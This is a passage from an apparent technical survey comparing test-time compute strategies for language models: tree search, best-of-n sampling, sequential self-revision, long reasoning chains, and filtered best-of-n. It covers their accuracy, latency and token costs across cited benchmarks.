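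Ordinary MCTS still did worse than repeated sampling in five of the six cases, much as Wu and colleagues had found with older models. The budget-guided version led in all six, but by no more than four points, which is about two of the 60 problems on AIME.

A physics test in the same paper used much more accurate step scores. The model completed each partial solution five times, and the score was the share of completions that matched the known answer. Even ordinary MCTS then beat repeated sampling with Qwen3-32B, by 32.6% to 24.0%. A deployed system cannot score this way because the correct answer isn't available, but the result suggests that inaccurate step scores are a major reason search often fails to help.

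For agents, each node may be a whole program or prompt that the model revises, and each evaluation can take a lot of compute. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) argue that standard MCTS explores too much when the budget allows only tens or hundreds of evaluations. Suppose C is √2, a parent has 16 visits, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A child that averaged 1 over four visits gets a selection value of 2.18, but a child that scored 0 on its only visit gets 2.35, so the search selects the lower-scoring child next.

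The ExTS method stretches the differences between high scores, estimates whether a new branch is worth more than deepening an old one, and lets only better nodes branch again. On hard LiveCodeBench programming problems, with 128 evaluations each, it solved 19.1%, compared with 18.1% for standard MCTS. On designing agent workflows, the only task with a reported dollar cost, it scored 3.1 points higher than an earlier search method and cost $15.26 instead of $26.09. These comparisons are with other search methods, so they don't show that search beats independent attempts.

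### Fewer tokens can take more time

Best-of-n generates all its candidates in one parallel run, while tree search has to stop after each step to score the results and select which to continue. On a chip with spare capacity, extra parallel candidates add little time, but every extra round of tree search adds latency.

The next table gives estimated generation times for the 8-billion-parameter model used earlier, on an idle A100 that takes 8 milliseconds per decode step. Each solution has ten steps, and step lengths have a mean of 50 tokens and a standard deviation of 15. Each round ends when its longest step is complete.

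| Method | Tokens generated | Consecutive decode steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 16,000 | 600 | 4.8 s |
| Beam search, N = 16 | 8,000 | 765 | 6.1 s |
| Lookahead search, N = 16, k = 1 | 15,200 | 1,450 | 11.6 s |
| MCTS, 64 rounds with two new steps each | 6,400 | 3,740 | 30 s |

Beam search uses half as many tokens as best-of-32 but takes 27% longer. Lookahead search uses as much compute as best-of-32 under Snell and colleagues' rule but takes more than twice as long. MCTS generates the fewest tokens but is by far the slowest. Running several MCTS rounds at once would shorten the wait, but each would start without the others' results. On a busy server, the token count is a better guide to total compute than the running time is, though the user still waits longer for tree search.

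Scoring can widen the gap if the reward model rereads every prefix. A reward model of the same size would add about 0.8 seconds to best-of-32. It would add 2.3 seconds to beam search if it reread every prefix, but 0.4 seconds if it kept its cache. *KV-PRM* (2026) scores from the language model's own KV cache instead of rereading the text. In beam search with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut scoring compute by a factor of more than 1,400 on each of four benchmarks, and average accuracy was almost the same as with a text-based scorer. With a similar-sized Ministral model, MCTS at n = 160 reached 51.4%, compared with 49.1% for a weighted vote over 200 complete solutions. Reducing scoring compute may therefore make search more competitive, although the repeated pauses would remain.

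Branches can share the cache of their common prefix, but the software may still reread that cache for every branch. *Optimize the Cob, Then the Kernel* (2026) reports this for vLLM's beam search. A search that may return to old branches also has to keep their caches or recompute them. According to *ArborKV* (2026), branching and backtracking make the cache substantially larger.

API customers may also pay for the prefix again each time they extend it. If each of the 64 MCTS rounds resends a 200-token problem and an average of 250 tokens of solution, the input totals 28,800 tokens, more than four times the output. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest their method for APIs that charge by the token, but their budgets exclude input tokens and the scorer's compute.

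Actual runs can be far slower than these estimates. Dalal and colleagues needed about a week on one A100 to run one subject's roughly 600 questions once with four beams, or about 17 minutes per question. Better software would probably cut this a lot, but a system this slow could not work as a chat service.

### When to use tree search

An operator should test the step scores before building a search system. One way is to take partial solutions from real prompts, complete each one 16 times, and check whether those with higher scores succeed more often. The test should cover early and late steps separately, because a scorer that is accurate only near the end cannot guide the first choices. If the ranking is poor, best-of-n is safer because it needs only a good score for the finished answer.

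Search helps most on problems that the model can solve step by step but rarely gets right in one attempt. On easy problems a few independent samples are enough, and on nearly impossible ones there may be no good prefix to continue. A small budget also favors search, since independent samples are then unlikely to include a correct solution. At larger budgets, best-of-n becomes about as likely as search to produce a correct solution, while search has more chances to follow steps that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

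Tree search can do little for short answers, because most of the text is already written when the first useful score arrives. Longer solutions offer more chances to redirect effort, but they also require more pauses for scoring, and the scores are often less reliable. Reasoning models are harder to search because they can correct their own mistakes, so a bad step doesn't always lead to a bad answer. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode because it used too much of the token budget, so their gains may not carry over to models that reason at length.

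## Sequential revision at equal compute

Instead of drawing independent responses, an operator can spend the budget in sequence, so that each attempt builds on earlier ones.

Sequential revision can take three forms. In prompted self-correction, an ordinary model is asked to criticize and improve its own answer. A revision model is trained further for this task on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. In a long chain of thought, the model reasons within a single response and may check or abandon ideas before it answers.

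### Sixteen attempts in three arrangements

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model used earlier makes 16 attempts of 500 tokens each at a 1,000-token prompt. The operator can run 16 independent attempts, four chains of four, or one chain of 16. Each attempt's context in a chain contains the prompt and all earlier attempts in that chain.

| Arrangement | Tokens written | Tokens read, if every call resends its context | Generation time on an idle A100 |
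|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 4.2 s |
| 4 × 4 | 8,000 | 28,000 | 17 s |
| 1 × 16 | 8,000 | 76,000 | 67 s |

The single chain takes 16 times as long because it needs 8,000 consecutive decode steps instead of 500. With the length variation assumed earlier, the 16 parallel attempts take nearly 6 seconds, which narrows the gap a little.

If the server keeps the KV cache, it processes only the 1,000 prompt tokens in all three cases, because the earlier attempts are already cached. The single chain still uses about 12% more FLOPs for generation, since each new token attends to a longer context.

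An API customer may pay for the full 76,000 tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens at peak times. At those rates, without a discount for cached input, four chains of four cost 1.25 times as much as 16 independent attempts, and one chain of 16 costs 2.25 times as much.

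Keeping only the latest four attempts in the context cuts the 76,000 tokens to 43,000. But it makes part of the cache useless, because the stored keys and values of later attempts depend on the dropped text. A server that would otherwise have processed only the prompt then has to reprocess another 22,000 tokens.

### When a revision helps

A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let p be the accuracy before the revision, r the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

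$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d,$$

which is positive only if p is below r/(r + d). If r is 20% and d is 10%, revision helps a model that is right half the time but hurts one that is right 80% of the time. If both rates stayed the same at every step, the accuracy of the latest answer would settle at r/(r + d), or 67%, however long the chain.

A system can avoid much of this loss by choosing among all the answers in the chain instead of returning the last one. If the verifier is perfect, spoiled answers do no harm. In that case, a revision beats a fresh sample whenever r is higher than the fresh sample's chance of success on the same unsolved problems. An operator can measure both rates on problems with known answers.

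Yang and colleagues tested prompted self-correction on current models. The model criticized its answer, then either approved it or wrote a new one. They compared this with a single answer, with two candidates, and with three candidates judged by the same model. The choice between two candidates was made by majority vote in maths and by the problem's public example tests in programming. The table shows accuracy and average cost per problem for 60 maths and 100 programming problems.

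| Method | Flash, maths | Qwen3-Next, maths | Flash, programming | Qwen3-Next, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 76.7% ($0.051) | 51.7% ($0.048) | 99% ($0.013) | 76% ($0.019) |
| Two candidates | 78.3% ($0.098) | 51.7% ($0.091) | 99% ($0.027) | 82% ($0.038) |
| Three candidates and a judge | 86.7% ($0.176) | 50.0% ($0.156) | 96% ($0.077) | 75% ($0.080) |
| Critique and revision | 80.0% ($0.096) | 50.0% ($0.059) | 98% ($0.017) | 76% ($0.025) |

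Self-correction changed the number of correct answers by at most two, which is well within chance for a single run. Its output token limit was four times that of a single answer, but it cost only 1.2 to 1.9 times as much, so equal token limits don't mean equal spending. Flash's revised maths answers cost about as much as a vote between two candidates and were about as accurate. But that vote is a weak baseline, because it cannot improve on the first answer unless one of the two is missing or unreadable.

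The three-candidate results also depend on how the system selects an answer. Across the study's five low-cost models, the judge selected a correct program in 376 of 500 cases. Using the public example tests to select from the same candidates gave a correct program in 453 cases, at a lower cost. A comparison that used only the judge would make parallel sampling look worse than it is.

Self-correction clearly hurt performance in app workflows, where an agent changes the environment as it acts and cannot start over. Reviewing its work after every two turns lowered Flash's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4% over 160 tasks and raised the cost by half.

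### Models trained to revise

Snell and colleagues (2024) concluded that prompting alone was largely ineffective for correcting mathematical reasoning, so they fine-tuned PaLM 2-S*, the model from their search experiments, to revise its answers to MATH problems.

To build the training data, they sampled 64 responses per problem in parallel and assembled artificial revision histories from them. Each history contained zero to four wrong answers, with each number equally likely, followed by a correct one. They preferred wrong answers that were fewer character edits away from the correct answer. They wanted to teach the model to find and repair a mistake instead of ignoring the earlier attempts and starting again.

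At test time, the model kept the latest four answers in its context. Its accuracy rose gradually over the chain, even beyond the four revisions covered by the training data. But it also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, probably because every earlier answer in the training histories was wrong. Snell and colleagues therefore chose the final answer from the whole chain, either by majority vote or with a verifier.

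With both selection rules, n sequential revisions did slightly better than n parallel attempts. The comparison is reasonably fair in that the parallel attempts came from the same fine-tuned model, but measuring the budget by the number of answers generated ignores the extra context and longer wait that revisions require.

They then varied the ratio of sequential to parallel attempts at a fixed budget. A verifier picked the best answer within each chain of revisions and then the best across chains. At larger budgets, a mixture of sequential and parallel attempts worked best. With 128 attempts per problem, the easiest problems did best with a single long chain, while harder ones needed several chains. Their explanation is that revision makes local repairs to an answer that is already roughly right, whereas independent attempts are more likely to try different approaches.

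Choosing the best ratio for each difficulty group matched or beat parallel best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. As in the search experiments, this comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty. A single ratio tuned on representative prompts doesn't require estimating difficulty but may save less compute.

Snell and colleagues also asked whether revision could replace a larger model. Suppose the alternative model has M times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. For equal total FLOPs, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

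$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1),$$

where the two D's are the numbers of tokens used in pretraining and in all later use. With M = 14, this allows a factor of 258 if inference uses 0.16 times as many tokens as pretraining, but only about 16 if it uses 22 times as many. Revision with the small model was generally better on easy problems or with light use, and the larger model was better on hard problems or with heavy use. A busy public service is closer to the second case.

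### Longer reasoning or more samples

A long chain of thought combines several attempts in one response, which matters most on problems where independent samples almost never succeed. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that the gains from parallel sampling level off on such problems under practical budgets, so further progress requires more compute per answer. In comparisons at equal budgets, neither sequential nor parallel sampling is consistently better.

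*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. It then extended the reasoning of the resulting model, s1-32B, by blocking the marker that ends it and adding the word "Wait". Repeated extensions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more of the 30 problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth extension, and too many extensions could send the model into repetitive loops. On MATH-500, accuracy stayed at 93.0% after two extensions.

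Muennighoff and colleagues take their results as evidence that sequential scaling is more effective than parallel scaling, but much of the difference comes from training. Their main parallel baseline was a majority vote over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model, without s1-32B's reasoning training. With one answer per problem, that model solved 26.7% of the AIME problems, while s1-32B solved 50% before any forced extension.

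Another of their tests used s1-32B for both approaches. The parallel methods generated 16 solutions and chose the answer by majority vote, with or without REBASE, the tree search described earlier. For the sequential method, the prompt allowed up to 512 reasoning steps. When compute was measured by average reasoning tokens, REBASE improved accuracy more than longer reasoning did, although that measure leaves out the compute for its reward model. At the 512-step setting, 12 of the 30 responses ran past the model's context window, and accuracy fell sharply.

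*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the strongest result for sequential reasoning. Sharma and Chopra tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond with three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. The models made these attempts either independently or in sequence, with each attempt building on the earlier ones, and a vote chose the final answer in both cases. Sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The table shows the results for six attempts.

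| Model | AIME 2025, sequential | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA-Diamond, sequential | GPQA-Diamond, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The limit of 4,096 tokens may explain much of the gap. If a competition problem needs 8,000 tokens of reasoning, an independent attempt stops before it reaches an answer, while a sequential attempt can continue from the previous one. The average gain was 25 points on AIME 2025 and 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, which would fit this explanation. A parallel baseline with fewer but longer attempts would test it.

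Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six attempts, the main comparison lists 66.7% for the sequential version and 56.7% for the parallel one. A separate comparison of voting rules lists at most 56.7% for the same sequential setting, which would at best tie the parallel version. The budget also counts only generated tokens. If each API call resends all earlier attempts, six full-length attempts require an extra 61,440 input tokens.

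*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) finds the opposite with three smaller reasoning models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. With a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens, a majority vote over several independent lines of reasoning was about 22% more accurate than one line extended with "Wait". Extending the reasoning too far could also lower accuracy. *ParaThinker* (2025) likewise finds that the accuracy of a single line levels off, and that a vote over 64 lines of up to 32,000 tokens each is far more accurate. That vote has a total budget of about two million tokens, so it shows how much parallel sampling can add when given a lot of compute.

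The two sides may disagree because they measure the effect of extra length at different points in a response. Extra length helps while the model is still working towards an answer, and helps much less after it would normally have stopped. An operator should therefore set the length limit high enough for most responses to finish, then use the remaining compute for more samples.

### How the task and training change the result

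Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed some of these complications in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by training small models from scratch on two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The Sudoku puzzles started with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The models had 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku.

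For each type of puzzle, one model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it fails and then backs up. This model therefore wrote out its mistakes and corrections in one long response. The other model learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts. Qin and colleagues compared the two at equal FLOPs on 200 new puzzles. They counted a puzzle as solved by a model if that model found a correct solution within the budget, which amounts to using a perfect verifier.

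The independent attempts did better on CountDown, and the long search did better on Sudoku. One reason is the quality of the training records. The depth-first search solved only 57% of the CountDown training puzzles, and the model that imitated it also learned to search inefficiently. The same kind of search, helped by common Sudoku strategies, solved about 98% of the Sudoku puzzles. Another reason Qin and colleagues give is that Sudoku has a deeper search tree, so a solution takes many more consecutive moves.

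Writing out every step also wasted tokens. The search model did about as well as independent sampling when trained on CountDown records with one intermediate step removed. This suggests the original model could do part of the work without writing it down.

Reinforcement learning then changed the CountDown comparison. The search model's accuracy rose to nearly 70% at 4,096 tokens, well above that of the search it had learned from. The other model solved just over 40% of puzzles with a single attempt, but its attempts became so similar that drawing more of them helped little. A parallel baseline can therefore look weak because training has reduced the variety of its samples. These models are thousands of times smaller than those used for general reasoning, so the result is better evidence that the task and training matter than that one method should be chosen over the other.

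### Feeding back only high-scoring responses

A chain that keeps every attempt in context also keeps the bad ones. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, study a version of best-of-n that filters them out:

1. Generate a response and score it with the reward model.
2. If the score is at least γ, add the response to the context for later attempts.
3. Repeat until there are n responses.
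4. Return the highest-scoring of all n, including those that never entered the context.

In the experiments, the context contained the three most recent accepted responses. The prompt included a warning that these might contain errors and an instruction to write a short critique followed by a complete new solution. If no response passes the threshold, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-n.

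Their theory treats the language model as a mixture of several "reference policies", or ways of answering. If h is the text in the context and τ labels a policy, the model's distribution is

$$\pi(y \mid h) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid h)\,\pi_\tau(y \mid x).$$

Good responses in the context raise the probability of the policy that tends to produce them, which makes even better responses more likely.

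For example, suppose a model uses policy A 90% of the time and policy B 10% of the time. Policy B produces an acceptable response half the time and the best possible one 5% of the time. Policy A produces an acceptable response 2% of the time and never the best one. A fresh sample has a 0.5% chance of being the best response. Once the context contains an acceptable response, the probability that the model uses policy B rises to 74%, and the next sample has a 3.7% chance of being the best response.

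Yu, Di and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed. Let N₀ be the number that plain best-of-n needs, N* the number needed if the model always used the best policy, and n̄ roughly the number of draws needed to identify that policy from accepted responses. Up to logarithmic factors, their method needs

$$n \approx N^{*} + \sqrt{\bar n\,(N_0-N^{*})} \qquad \text{if } N_0 > \bar n,$$

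and otherwise about N₀, the same as plain best-of-n. In the example, N₀ is about 200 and N* about 20. With a permitted error of 0.1, n̄ is about 21, so the formula gives about 80 samples instead of 200. Filtering therefore helps when the best response is rare but acceptable ones are fairly common.

Huang, Block and colleagues showed that N₀ is close to the best possible in the worst case for methods that always sample from the original prompt. Filtering can need fewer samples because it changes the context.

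The theory makes strong assumptions. Each training sequence must contain repeated answers from a single policy, and the model must have learned this process perfectly. Every response above the threshold must also be more likely, by at least a fixed factor, under the best policy than under any other. The sample formula applies to a version that waits for several accepted responses before using any of them, but the experiments used a version that starts using them as soon as it has one.

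The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and three sets of competition problems. An 8-billion-parameter process reward model scored the responses. With the same number of responses, filtering consistently beat plain best-of-n and was more stable than keeping every attempt. Its lead held or grew on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but the other methods gradually caught up on the remaining three benchmarks.

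Without filtering, sequential attempts did slightly worse than best-of-n on easier MATH problems and much better on harder ones. Snell and colleagues, by contrast, found that long chains worked best on easy problems. The results may differ because Snell and colleagues used a model trained to revise, while this test used a prompt to make a model without that training look for errors even in good answers.

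The threshold needs some tuning. On MATH-500, values from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 and 0.99 were worse. With a threshold of 0.97 and 128 attempts, 383 of the 500 problems ended with a full set of three accepted responses. Many of these problems probably didn't need 128 attempts, so a stopping rule might have saved more compute than the filter. Comparing the method with best-of-n that stops at the same threshold would show how much the feedback adds.

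Filtering also did better when Yu, Di and colleagues stopped all methods as soon as best-of-n finished. The results closely matched those at equal numbers of responses, which suggests the test measured throughput over many questions rather than the time taken to answer one.

The filter can also amplify the reward model's mistakes. A wrong answer with a high score enters the context and makes similar answers more likely, whereas in plain best-of-n it affects only the final choice. With a different reward model that scores only complete answers, accuracy fell slightly at large budgets, and Yu, Di and colleagues suspect over-optimization. An operator should therefore check accepted responses against trusted labels before letting them influence later attempts.
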